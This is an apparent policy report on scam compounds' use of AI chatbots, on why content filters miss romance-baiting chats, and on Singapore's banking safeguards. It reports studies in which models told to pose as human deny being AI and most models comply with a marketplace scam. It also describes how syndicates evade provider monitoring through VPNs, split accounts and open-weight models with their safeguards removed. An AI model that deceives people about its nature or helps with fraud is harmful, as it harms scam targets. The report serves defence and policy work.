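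Meta told Ang (2025), in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*, that it had disrupted close to 8 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres since the start of that year. That is about 27 accounts in less than eleven months for each of the 300,000 people thought to work in compounds. Koorimannil used dozens of profiles at once, so the removals may have cleared each worker's profiles only about once. Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* reports that WhatsApp banned 6.8 million accounts in the first half of 2025, some of them before the centres could use them.

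The AI companies' published cases can't show how common this misuse is, since each company chooses which cases to describe. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel ones and does not consider them typical. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for fraud. The true ratio may be much lower, because requests to check a suspicious message are easy to recognise, while scammers' requests often look like ordinary translation and [filters miss many of them](#).

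### When a user writes about escape

OpenAI could not determine whether any particular user in Poipet was a captive. The conversations about detention and escape could have come from a worker planning to leave, a manager looking for someone who had left, or a translator passing messages between them. A ban is an appropriate response to a manager, but it does not help a captive, whose bosses may beat workers for falling behind.

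A model should answer a worker's plea for help, but the reply can put the worker in danger because workers may share accounts and some compound software takes screenshots. The reply should be short, begin with a warning that someone else may read the chat, and explain how to reach an embassy or an anti-trafficking organisation. It should also tell workers who signed a contract that they can still be trafficking victims if they were deceived into agreeing. An automatic alert to the account's email address could expose the worker, because a manager may control the inbox.

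A trained person at the company should then read the surrounding conversations and decide whom to tell. The worker's embassy or a group such as HAART Kenya, which helped rescue Okindo, is often safer to contact first than the local police. Compound operators have had advance warning of raids, and Cambodia has failed to recognise trafficking victims.

Rescuers also need an address. Workers often connect through a VPN, and OpenAI could place the network only "in or around Poipet". If a captive's plea for help gives no more precise location, a dormitory list in a manager's account may still name the building, which is a reason to search the whole network before closing it.

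Scammers keep taking money while investigators read. A provider could agree on a short deadline with police and meanwhile pass the targets' details to messaging companies and banks. The March operation in Bangkok is some evidence that cooperation can work. Thai police rescued more than 300 trafficked people, according to The Nation's *FBI and Meta Join Forces with Thai Police* (2026), although nobody has shown that company data led to any particular rescue.

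The job advertisements need a much faster response, because the people they target may still be at home. Jacob Sims, an expert on transnational crime, told Ang that recruiters had found many trafficking victims on Facebook. A provider that sees someone making such an advertisement can send the image to social networks, which can look for copies, remove them and warn anyone who replied. OpenAI says it shared "relevant indicators" from Poipet with other companies, but does not say whether these included the advertisements.

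## Why content filters miss these chats, and what could catch them

AI companies can't have people read every conversation, so they rely partly on content filters, programs that label messages as harmful or harmless. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers can build into their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API.

Ethics rules kept the researchers from sending real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues based on a scammers' playbook. Each covered seven days of the Hook and the Line, with 30 to 50 messages a day. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 tax scams, 250 online-shopping scams and 250 ordinary chats. The researchers ran every message through each filter and counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged even one message.

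| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 has categories for several kinds of crime, and it flagged almost all the tax scams, which were short and threatening. The other two filters mainly look for abusive language and missed every openly fraudulent dialogue. No filter correctly detected a romance-baiting scam. All the flags on those chats were mistakes, such as OpenAI's filter labelling a message that included "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

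### Why friendly messages get through

A filter that judges one message at a time can detect almost nothing wrong in a romance-baiting chat, because the evidence of fraud is outside the message. The sender is playing a character, is writing to a hundred other people and will soon pass the recipient to a specialist. A stricter filter would not help, because it would also flag messages between ordinary couples.

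Long conversations make the problem worse because every message gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. Each seven-day dialogue contained 210 to 350 messages. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues, nearly a fifth, for the wrong reason. If each flagged dialogue contained one mistake, the filter was wrong only about once in 1,100 to 1,900 messages.

The artificial dialogues limit what the test can show. GPT-4.1 wrote them and checked that they contained the expected tactics, and three human experts reviewed a random 40%. Real chat workers are less tidy and may mention money too early or insult someone who rejects them, which a filter might catch. The tax scams may have been easier to catch than real ones, since GPT-4.1 wrote them to be urgent and threatening. The dialogues also stopped before the Sinker, when the scammer asks for money.

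The filters were not new either. The researchers reported their results to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, a year before the paper appeared, and the paper mentions no replies. They released the dialogues and testing code, so anyone can repeat the test on newer filters. A newer filter would probably recognise more kinds of fraud, but if it still checked one message at a time, each message would look just as friendly.

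An AI provider may have even less to examine than the filters did, because compound workers often submit only single messages.

Models can also refuse to help. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for the UK's AI Security Institute. They made 12 requests in a row for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company bosses. The models refused or gave nothing usable in 88.5% of cases. They helped more when the requests hid their purpose, and the researchers call for safeguards that detect intent across long conversations.

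These results are reassuring about people who ask a chatbot how to run a scam, but compound workers already have playbooks. Models also don't always refuse obvious fraud. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, one of ten current models refused every time to run a simple marketplace scam, while most of the others nearly always complied.

### Asking whether the other person is an AI

A suspicious target who asks whether they are chatting with an AI may not get a truthful answer. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, three commercial models instructed to pose as human never admitted to being AI.

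*RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark, used questions that 784 people from 49 countries had written or spoken. It gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, without telling them what to say about being AI. When asked directly, individual models said they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so developers can probably change this behaviour through training. But a single instruction to hide that they were AI reduced the rate to below 30% for even the best models, and anyone automating a romance scam has a reason to give that instruction.

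Many people never ask whether they are talking to an AI, and only 31% of the participants' questions did so directly. The share was lower in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. The European Union and California now require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but a syndicate that already breaks fraud and trafficking laws is unlikely to comply.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that users check whether a chat partner is a model by setting a task that people do better, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Models may soon learn to solve any particular puzzle. The test is also little use against today's compounds, where a captive can solve the puzzle and then go back to pasting replies from ChatGPT.

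### Judging the whole conversation

A better detector would follow how a conversation develops. Gressel and colleagues propose looking for conversations that become intimate unusually fast and then turn to money.

In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how well software can follow a scam as it develops. They collected 177,989 reports from a public scam tracker run by the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, and extracted 11,573 scams that involved several rounds of conversation. At each step of a scam, the software estimated how likely the scammer was to make the final demand next, for example for money or passwords.

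One measure was how often the software gave a higher risk score to a moment near the demand than to an earlier one. Guessing would score 50%. BERT, a small and fairly old language model that the researchers trained on the reports, scored 83.4%. Four much larger general models without that training scored between 63% and 70%. A crude rule that only counted rounds of conversation scored 77.6%, so BERT had learned only a little beyond the fact that a long conversation is probably near its end.

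When the researchers set each method to raise false alarms at 10% of the safer moments, the first alert came on average between 1.3 and 2 rounds before the demand. That might be enough time for a messaging app to warn the target.

Every conversation in the benchmark is a scam, so it can't show how often the software would flag an innocent couple, which is what matters most to an AI provider. The 10% figure covers only alarms that came too early in a scam. The conversations come from victims' later accounts, which a language model sorted into stages. They are usually short, while romance baiting can go on for weeks.

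Some tools are meant for the target to use. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assign messages from the app Line to one of seven stages of a romance scam, then explains the stage and advises on prevention. It also reads earlier messages, which its developers consider necessary for good detection. Such a tool can help a target who already has doubts, but those who trust the scammer have no reason to use it.

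AI models can be inconsistent at detecting fraud. In one test by Mai and colleagues, a model received a series of requests that together pointed to fraud. It refused in one run, reasoning that "this progression strongly indicates malicious intent", but supplied the technical details in another run when given the same request. A provider would therefore need a separate detector that applies the same standard each time.

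### Comparing everything one account does

Providers can look for misuse across a user's conversations. *Magnet* (2026) argues that checks on single conversations fail when someone spreads a harmful project over many harmless-looking ones, and that providers should monitor what a user builds up over time.

A simple way to look for romance baiting could be to compare how many people each account's user is writing to. Koorimannil, posing as Ella from Singapore, had more than a hundred correspondents, while a lonely man who asks for help writing to one woman has only one. If all of Koorimannil's translations had gone through one account, the provider would have seen the same persona tell the same story in a dozen languages to people who did not know about one another. Other signs come from how a compound is organised, but each has innocent explanations.

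| Sign on the accounts | Why a compound shows it | Who else shows it |
|---|---|---|
| One life story told to dozens of people in several languages | Each worker plays a few characters to many targets | Novelists and role-players, though few paste in strangers' replies |
| Records of staff debts, fines and dormitory places | Managers use the chatbot for office work | Factories and hostels that house their staff |
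| Many accounts active during the same long shifts | Hundreds of people work together for 12 to 16 hours a day | Call centres |
| Several accounts on one device or payment card | The company supplies the equipment | Families, schools and internet cafés |
| A language or location that does not fit the claimed identity | Workers use VPNs and pose as foreigners | Migrants and travellers |

OpenAI has combined signs like these in a case that did not involve a scam compound. The users of a few accounts wrote emails for a consulting firm supposedly in Hong Kong. They used the simplified Chinese characters common on the mainland, connected through VPNs and worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China. In an earlier report, OpenAI said that linking accounts and patterns of behaviour had revealed connections between seemingly unrelated activities.

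Compounds can hide some of these signs. Many workers reach ChatGPT through a VPN or use free accounts, which leave no payment record. Di Girolamo found that one product linked to the 007TG suite advertised a way to keep platforms from detecting that one user was running many accounts. The work itself is harder to hide, because a worker who has to keep a hundred people interested needs the same character and much the same plot every day. Splitting the work among several accounts would help hide it but would slow the worker down.

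### Why one detector is not enough

Even a very accurate detector will flag mostly innocent people if scammers are rare. As an example with invented figures, suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to scammers. Its detector catches 95% of scammers and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The detector flags 950 scammers, along with 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, which is about 100,000 innocent users. Only about one flagged account in a hundred belongs to a scammer. If reviewers spent half an hour on each flagged account, the work would take about 25 people a year.

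Suppose the provider adds a second sign, independent of the first, that appears on 80% of scammers' accounts and 1% of innocent ones. Of the 950 scammers, 760 show it, and of the 100,000 innocent users, about 1,000 do. One reviewer could check these 1,760 accounts in 22 weeks, and 43% of them would belong to scammers. The provider would miss 240 scammers, up from 50.

| Illustrative result | Scammers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
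|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 950 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent signs | 760 | About 1,000 | 43% |
| Two signs that often make the same mistakes | 760 | 50,000 | 1.5% |

The last row shows what happens when the detectors' errors are not independent. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 50,000 innocent users would remain flagged. For example, a man worried about his online girlfriend might paste her messages into ChatGPT and ask whether she is genuine. A detector that recognises scam language would flag him, and a second detector that read the same text probably would too, because the messages really are from a scammer. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, so users like him are common.

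The second sign therefore has to come from a different kind of evidence. The worried man's account would not share a device with 30 others, and WhatsApp would not have banned his number for messaging hundreds of strangers. Accounts at a call centre might share devices, but their messages would not contain the same love story.

The result also depends on how many scammers there are, and 1,000 may be too low, given the size of the compounds' workforce and how routinely insiders used ChatGPT. If 10,000 of the 100 million accounts belonged to scammers, the first detector's flags would be right about 9% of the time, and flags based on both independent signs would be right 88% of the time. Scammers also work in groups, so one correctly flagged account can lead to others that the detectors missed.

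### Clues from vendors, messaging companies and banks

Other companies hold much of the independent evidence. WhatsApp's tip about the Poipet network, for example, was based on activity that OpenAI could not see. When a victim complains, banks and police learn the mule account's number, the cryptocurrency wallet or the fake trading site's address. An AI provider could search the text its users have submitted for these details. An exact match with a mule account's number is much stronger evidence than an affectionate tone, though the provider would still have to check that the user was not a victim or a translator.

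A victim's complaint usually comes too late to save that person's money, but it can still help others, because the same worker may be chatting with a hundred more people. If the AI provider uses the complaint to find the worker's account, it can share information that helps messaging companies identify and warn the other targets.

An AI provider could require a reply-software vendor to tag every request with a code that identifies the customer without naming them. The provider could then compare all of one customer's messages and cut off that customer without harming lawful exporters who use the same software.

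A vendor that knowingly serves compounds could falsify the codes, for example by changing them every hour. But genuine sales departments talk to the same buyers for months, so a vendor whose customers all seem to vanish within an hour would stand out. The provider could then ask for customer records and close the vendor's account if it got no convincing answer.

Closing the account would achieve little if the vendor could switch to another provider the same day, as the makers of CloudSeven could have done because it connected to many models. Di Girolamo recommends a standard system for reporting abuse to the companies whose services criminals use. He also suggests that police record which AI and cloud services they find in the software they investigate. If police shared these records, each provider could learn of vendors that another had already banned.

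### Identity checks for API customers

Providers have begun to verify the identity of API customers, as C4ADS recommends, but only in some cases. In April 2025, OpenAI was considering a compulsory identity check for organisations that wanted some of its upcoming models, which it said would reduce unsafe use (Singh, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now ask for business documents, a government-issued ID or both before a customer can use certain products or models. It may also ask for a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so a scam vendor that needs only an older model for translation may be unaffected.

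Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar system "for a few use cases". Individuals show an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

These checks would probably have stopped only one of the two vendors that C4ADS investigated. KT would probably have failed them, because its supposed operator is not on Singapore's business register. 007TG could have applied through HiSeven, the marketing company that seems to have been its public face. It would probably have passed a check of documents, because the problem was what its customers did.

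Scammers can also buy identities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds paid $70 to $100 for each one they used to set up a social media profile. Requiring a live selfie makes a stolen document harder to use, although the sellers of Haotian's face-swapping software claim that they can now defeat such checks. A compound can also force any of the hundreds of people it holds to pass the check with their own passport and face. The account would then be in a captive's name, and investigators who relied on the identity check might mistake a victim for the organiser.

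Identity checks are still useful because without them a banned vendor could open a new account in minutes. If every new account needs another real person and another registered company, the vendor has to spend more, and the provider gets a name or address to compare with those it has already banned. The checks matter less for the free chatbot, where a compound worker needs only an ordinary user account. Extending them to everyone would burden millions of people to stop a small number of scammers.

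### Privacy and people wrongly flagged

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A provider that compares all of a user's conversations over several months can learn much more about that user than it could by checking one message at a time. A scam worker's targets, whose messages the worker pastes into the chatbot, have not agreed to this monitoring either.

A provider can limit the intrusion by having software do the comparison and keep only the results, such as the number of different people to whom an account has told the same story. Staff would open the conversations only when independent signs pointed to a scam. In the illustrative example, reviewers would still read the private messages of about 1,000 innocent people to find 760 scammers. That seems justified if each scammer is deceiving dozens of people, provided that the reviewers delete what they don't need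 and the company publishes how often they are wrong.

Identity documents raise similar worries. When Anthropic introduced its checks, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside verification company, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic does not use them to train its models. Anthropic staff can view the records when necessary, for example during an appeal. Users have to trust both companies to use the data only as promised.

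Some lawful work looks very much like a scam. A freelance translator for an international dating agency may handle affectionate letters between dozens of strangers, in several languages, late into the night. A provider should ask the translator for an explanation before closing the account, and an identity or business check could help show that the work is legitimate. Such a check only works if someone can correct its mistakes. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override its verification results, though some customers may be able to retry or appeal. Anthropic lets people who have lost their accounts submit an appeal form. A translator without a passport or another accepted document would have trouble with either system.

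Providers can more easily tell lonely users from scammers by counting how many strangers an account is courting than by looking for emotional language. Someone who spends every evening talking to an AI companion writes affectionate messages, so a detector for emotional language would flag them constantly. But those messages go to one character and contain no staff records or payment instructions.

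If a flagged user turns out to be a scammer's target, the provider should warn them and leave the account open. Chatbots can already give good warnings. In every scam operation that OpenAI described in October 2025, it had also seen ChatGPT help people recognise the scam and advise them on staying safe.

### Models that no provider can watch

All these methods require the text to pass through a company that can examine it. A syndicate can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, a model whose files the developer has published, and running it on its own computers.

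Open-weight models may also be more likely to help, because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Mai and colleagues tested two models altered in this way, which gave ready-to-use or better material in 22.5% of their replies, compared with 5.6% across all the models tested.

Many users of open models still depend on a company, because they pay a hosting service to run the model. CloudSeven's code included connections to several such services. These hosts could apply the same account checks, demand customer codes from vendors and share reports of abuse. Some would do this badly or not at all, and vendors would look for those hosts.

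AI providers cannot monitor or block a syndicate that runs a model on its own computers, because the model sends nothing to an outside company. Running one takes money and technical staff, but the larger syndicates have both, and insiders described teams that already included AI specialists. Managers already worry about surveillance, so stricter monitoring by providers gives them another reason to switch to their own models.

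Monitoring accounts is still worthwhile while compounds rely on commercial chatbots, since any of those accounts may lead investigators to a building, a vendor or a list of targets. It will become less useful as syndicates move to their own models. Messaging companies, phone companies and banks will still be able to act, because the messages and money pass through them whichever model wrote the text.

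## Singapore: delays, account locks and police orders

Scam victims in Singapore lost S$1.11 billion (about US$870 million) in 2024, according to Malay Mail (2026). The police have tackled scams alongside two regulators, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) for banks and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for phone companies. Their measures now cover almost every point where a scam uses a bank or a phone network.

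Most of the older measures protect customers from someone who has stolen their login. But victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scam cases reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Two newer measures can affect these payments: a rule that slows large withdrawals and a police power to restrict a victim's own accounts.

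### Safeguards against a stolen login

Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or card details, usually on a fake website. Typically, a text that seems to come from a bank links to a copy of the bank's site. The customer types in a password and any codes the site asks for, and the scammer uses them to log in from another phone and transfer the money out.

The first safeguard applies to text messages, which can arrive under a company's name instead of a phone number. Scammers used to put banks' names on their messages. Since January 2023, companies have had to register these names, and IMDA reported that text scam cases fell 70% in three months. Phone companies may accept named texts only from licensed intermediaries, and they must scan every text for web addresses on a list of malicious sites. Some scammers have moved to channels the registry doesn't cover. Police describe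 fake parcel notices sent through Apple's iMessage from random email addresses.

A scammer who gets a customer's login still faces a waiting period. Singapore's banks use a digital token, a feature of the banking app that approves logins and payments in place of texted passwords, which the Philippines is also moving away from. When someone activates a token on a new device, the bank must block risky actions for 12 hours, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). During that time nobody can add a payee, raise the transfer limit, change the contact details or switch off alerts.

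The bank also has to alert the customer immediately when someone activates a token, and whenever money leaves the account. A customer who sees a strange alert can press a "kill switch". At DBS, one of Singapore's largest banks, the switch blocks mobile and online access to the account, according to the bank's *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*.

Money Lock lets customers set aside part of their savings in advance so that nobody can transfer it digitally, as the minister Sun (2025) told parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each.

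These safeguards do much less against romance baiting, where the alerts only confirm payments that the victim meant to make. Money Lock makes savings harder to reach, but a victim who believes in the investment can have them unlocked. The most useful obstacle is probably the delay that the major banks now impose when customers raise their transfer limit, because a victim often has to raise it before sending an unusually large sum.

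### Who pays for a phishing loss

Under the Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of guidelines in effect since 16 December 2024, losses in certain phishing cases fall first on the bank, then on the phone company and last on the customer. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* calls this order a "waterfall".

The bank first checks whether it met its five duties:

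- It imposed the 12-hour waiting period.
- It sent alerts about the new token and other risky activity.
- It sent an alert for each outgoing payment.
- It provided a 24-hour reporting line and a kill switch.
- It monitored accounts for rapid withdrawals. MAS added this duty after a public consultation and gave the banks an extra six months to comply.

If the bank failed in any of these duties, it pays. If not, the phone company checks whether it met its own three duties, which are to accept texts with a sender name only from licensed intermediaries, block such texts from any other source and filter out malicious links. If the phone company failed, it pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework, however convincing the fake website was.

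Suppose a customer enters their login on a fake bank site and loses S$20,000. If the bank let the scammer add a payee three hours after activating a new token, the bank pays. If the bank did everything right but the phone company delivered a text with a link that was already on the list of known scam links, the phone company pays. If the bank did everything right and the link was too new to be on the list, the customer bears the loss.

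The framework therefore rewards companies for following a list of procedures, and banks have little financial reason to do more once they have followed it. The procedures may not be enough when money leaves quickly. In February 2026 the MP Gabriel Lam asked whether MAS would review banks' responsibility for transactions that happen within seconds despite alerts, according to Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Banks can also make goodwill payments to victims.

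The framework covers only cases in which a scammer impersonates a legitimate organisation, obtains the customer's login through a fake website and then makes the payment. It excludes payments that victims authorise in investment and love scams, as well as malware scams and losses by corporate customers (Mondaq, 2024). A victim who sends S$100,000 to a fake trading platform can't claim anything under it, whereas Britain requires banks to refund many such victims.

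Phishing accounted for S$9.6 million (2.3%) of the S$410.6 million that victims lost in the first half of 2026. Even if banks and phone companies had paid for every phishing loss, victims would have borne nearly 98% of the total. The framework also exempts the messaging apps and social networks where most scams begin. Some respondents to the consultation wanted it to cover messaging platforms, but the regulators did not add them.

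### The rule against emptying an account

On 15 October 2025, the seven major retail banks began to slow transfers that would quickly empty an account. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the rule applies to personal accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer, added to the withdrawals of the previous 24 hours, would remove more than half of the balance, the bank either holds it for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank does the same with every later transfer from the account.

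If a man with S$60,000 in his account sends S$35,000, or 58% of his balance, to a fake trading platform, the bank holds or rejects the transfer. If he instead sends S$20,000 in the morning and S$15,000 in the evening, the first transfer goes through and the bank holds or rejects the second.

Now suppose he sends S$10,000 a week for six weeks. The first payment is a sixth of his balance and the second is a fifth of what remains. His balance is then S$40,000, which is too low for the rule to apply, so he loses all S$60,000 without triggering it. Many romance-baiting victims could fall outside the rule because they often pay in instalments. The banks' other checks may still catch these payments.

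The association says a minimum below S$50,000 would cause too many false alarms. The S$50,000 minimum leaves out people whose life savings are smaller. Banks also apply it to each account separately, so it doesn't protect someone with S$120,000 split evenly between three accounts.

A one-day delay works best against scams that depend on panic. A fake police officer who says the customer's money is in danger needs it moved immediately, and a victim with a day to think may call a relative. In romance baiting, the specialist handling the Sinker can dismiss the delay as bureaucracy. The bank releases a held payment automatically after 24 hours, so the victim doesn't have to argue for it. A rejection is probably more effective because the customer has to verify the payment with the bank before trying again, which gives staff a chance to ask about it.

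Customers who can't wait can ask for an earlier release. According to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, the bank's customers do this at a cash machine with a card and PIN. This would stop a thief in another country who has only the online login, but not one who has persuaded the customer to make the request.

The rule does not cover cash withdrawn at branches or cash machines. Police report that scammers posing as officials still have victims deposit cash into their accounts or hand over cash, gold and luxury watches to couriers. This practice began before the rule, but the rule gives scammers another reason to avoid digital transfers.

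Many customers disliked the delays. Fintech News Singapore (2025) reported negative reactions on Reddit, and one letter to The Straits Times complained about holds on transfers to the writer's own account at another bank. The association and MAS replied that the sending bank can't verify who owns an account elsewhere. Customers can't opt out or approve a recipient in advance. This is inconvenient, but a scammer could talk the people the rule is meant to protect into opting out.

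### When the victim does not believe the warning

Police often know that someone is being scammed before the victim does. In the first half of 2026, they worked with banks on three operations that sent more than 11,700 texts to over 9,180 scam victims. Police estimate that this prevented S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per person. Nobody can observe how much money the victims would otherwise have sent, so the estimate is uncertain. The method is still promising for romance baiting because it does not require the victim to report the scam first.

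Parliament passed the Protection from Scams Act in January 2025 to protect victims who trust the scammer more than the police, and it came into force on 1 July that year. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out when a police officer may issue a Restriction Order. The officer must reasonably believe that a person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow money to benefit one. The officer must also consider the order necessary to protect that person, and must have tried other ways of convincing them.

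The order goes to the seven major banks by default, and police can add others. It blocks transfers, cash machine use, credit cards and loans. It lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times by up to 30 days each, for a maximum of 180 days. Police can use this time to gather evidence or ask relatives to help persuade the victim. The victim can apply to the police for access to their money to pay bills and daily expenses.

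The regulatory news service Vixio reported that MPs worried in parliament that police would overuse the power, and that one asked how much evidence a "reasonable belief" requires. The more basic objection is that adults are entitled to make their own decisions about their money, including bad ones. Fintech News Singapore quoted a commentator who accepted the need to prevent scams but wanted the law to respect financial autonomy.

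The government replies that the orders are a temporary last resort and that a delay could cost a victim their life savings. Sun told parliament that police should impose or lift orders within hours, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

A better reply to the autonomy objection is that stopping the payment protects what the victim is trying to do. A woman who sends her savings to a fake gold-trading platform has not chosen to take a risk on gold, because nobody is buying any for her. The Act is consistent with this reasoning because police can use it only if they believe the money would go to a scammer, so they can't use it to stop a genuine but foolish investment.

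The Act gives rather weak protection against police mistakes. The person under the order or a joint account holder can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police, who leads the force that issued it. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the commissioner's decision is final. An appeal to someone outside the police would be fairer. In March 2026 the MP Kenneth Tiong asked about milder restrictions, such as transfer limits that leave automatic bill payments running, so that victims would not have to apply for each withdrawal.

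Police have rarely used the power so far. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026 and lifted one early, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). By 30 June the total was 18, or about one every three weeks since the Act began. The low number eases concerns about overuse, but it also means the orders directly protected very few people. About 790 scam cases in the first half of 2026 involved losses of at least S$100,000. The threat of an order may have persuaded some other victims to stop sending money, but police have published no figures on this.

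The orders also do not apply to cryptocurrency exchanges, so a victim who has already bought cryptocurrency can still send it to the scammer. Sun acknowledged the risk but said the government would start with banks. In August 2026 the government introduced a wider bill, which would make it easier for police and companies to share information about scams. In the debate the following month, Goh, a senior minister of state, also answered questions about proposed orders to disable accounts and limit services (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*).

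### What the banks say about their monitoring

A bank needs only arithmetic to tell whether a transfer takes out more than half of an account, but judging whether a smaller payment looks suspicious is harder. A machine-learning model, which learns patterns from past transactions, could help. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), banks consider customers' profiles, spending patterns and potential vulnerability to scams. DBS describes round-the-clock monitoring, and OCBC says it may call customers to ask what a payment is for. None of these descriptions explains what part AI plays.

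The association does report that security measures at the major banks prevented S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. Victims lost about S$83 million a month in the first half of that year, so the banks prevented roughly S$1 in losses for every S$7.50 lost. The S$78 million covers all the banks' measures, so it doesn't show how much software contributed. It also doesn't show how many genuine payments the banks delayed, which customers would need to know to judge whether the monitoring is worth the inconvenience.

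A model could detect scam payments much better with records from both the sending and receiving banks. The bank that holds the mule account may see ten strangers paying in, but it doesn't know that one of them is a retiree who has just emptied a savings account at another bank.

MAS, the government's technology agency GovTech, the police and several banks are testing whether AI models trained on such combined data detect more scams. The police brief of August 2026 describes the test but gives no results. In a simpler trial, police gave selected banks the numbers of scam-linked accounts and details of their holders. For every account police shared, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Police did not publish how many accounts they shared, but the ratio suggests that victims' complaints reveal at most half of the accounts scammers use.

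GovTech says one of its systems analyses more than 600,000 websites a day and helps the authorities block those that look like scams. Police disrupted more than 52,200 scam websites in the first half of 2026, up from 30,200 a year earlier. Such action could remove a romance-baiting syndicate's fake trading platform, although the syndicate could cheaply set up another. GovTech also uses a model to check about three million transactions a day on Singpass, the national digital identity system, for signs that someone has misused an account, for example to open mule accounts.

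### How much of the fall in losses the measures explain

Scam cases fell 27.6%, from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025. Losses fell 17.9% to S$913.1 million, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). In the first half of 2026, cases fell 14.4% and losses fell 17.9% from a year earlier.

The fall in cases is more reliable than the fall in losses, because police often raise their loss estimates later. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) attributes an earlier increase to cases being reclassified.

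| January to June | Scam cases | Losses first published | Losses after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26,563 | S$385.6 million | S$522.4 million |
| 2025 | 19,644 | S$456.4 million | S$500.2 million |
| 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million | – |

The reported 17.9% fall compares a revised figure for 2025 with a first figure for 2026. Comparing the first figures for both years gives a 10% fall. If police later raise the 2026 figure by as much as they raised the 2024 figure, losses will turn out to have increased.

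The police credit several factors for the improvement, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, the blocking of websites and the prosecution of money mules. Cases that began with a phone call fell by almost half. No one has measured what each factor contributed, but comparing types of scam gives some clues. Measures that keep scammers from reaching people should reduce the number of cases, and measures that slow payments should reduce the loss per case.

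| Scam type | Losses, first half of 2025 | Losses, first half of 2026 | Average loss per case, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | S$178.9 million | S$169.8 million | S$66,500 and S$75,300 |
| Impersonating officials | S$132.9 million | S$90.8 million | S$75,000 and S$66,600 |
| Job | S$64.0 million | S$34.9 million | S$23,600 and S$15,500 |
| Phishing | S$30.0 million | S$9.6 million | S$8,000 and S$3,100 |
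| Internet love | S$12.2 million | S$8.4 million | S$28,500 and S$22,700 |
| Business email | S$19.5 million | S$57.3 million | S$125,000 and S$218,700 |

Phishing cases fell by only 18%, but the average loss fell by more than 60%. Scammers still got people's details almost as often but took much less money from each victim, which is what the banks' safeguards should achieve. A few very large thefts in early 2025 could explain some of the fall in the average loss, but the banks' waiting periods, alerts and holds probably explain much of it.

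Investment scams, which probably include most romance-baiting cases, show the opposite pattern. Cases fell by 16%, perhaps because the authorities removed more advertisements and accounts, but the average loss rose by 13%. The rapid-withdrawal rule applied throughout the first half of 2026, so if it saved much money in these cases, something else outweighed the effect. The average loss from internet love scams fell, but there were only 373 cases in the half-year, so a few large losses can change the average considerably.

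Losses from business email scams, in which someone impersonates a supplier or a boss, nearly tripled. The safeguards for personal accounts were not designed to stop these scams. Excluding them, losses fell by about 26%, so the total may understate how much safer ordinary customers became.

Most of the fall in losses seems to have come before the new rapid-withdrawal rule had been in force for long, which suggests caution about crediting the rule. Subtracting the revised first-half figure from the 2025 total leaves about S$413 million for the second half of that year, almost the same as in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because police may since have revised the annual total, and the increase in business email losses could hide an improvement elsewhere.

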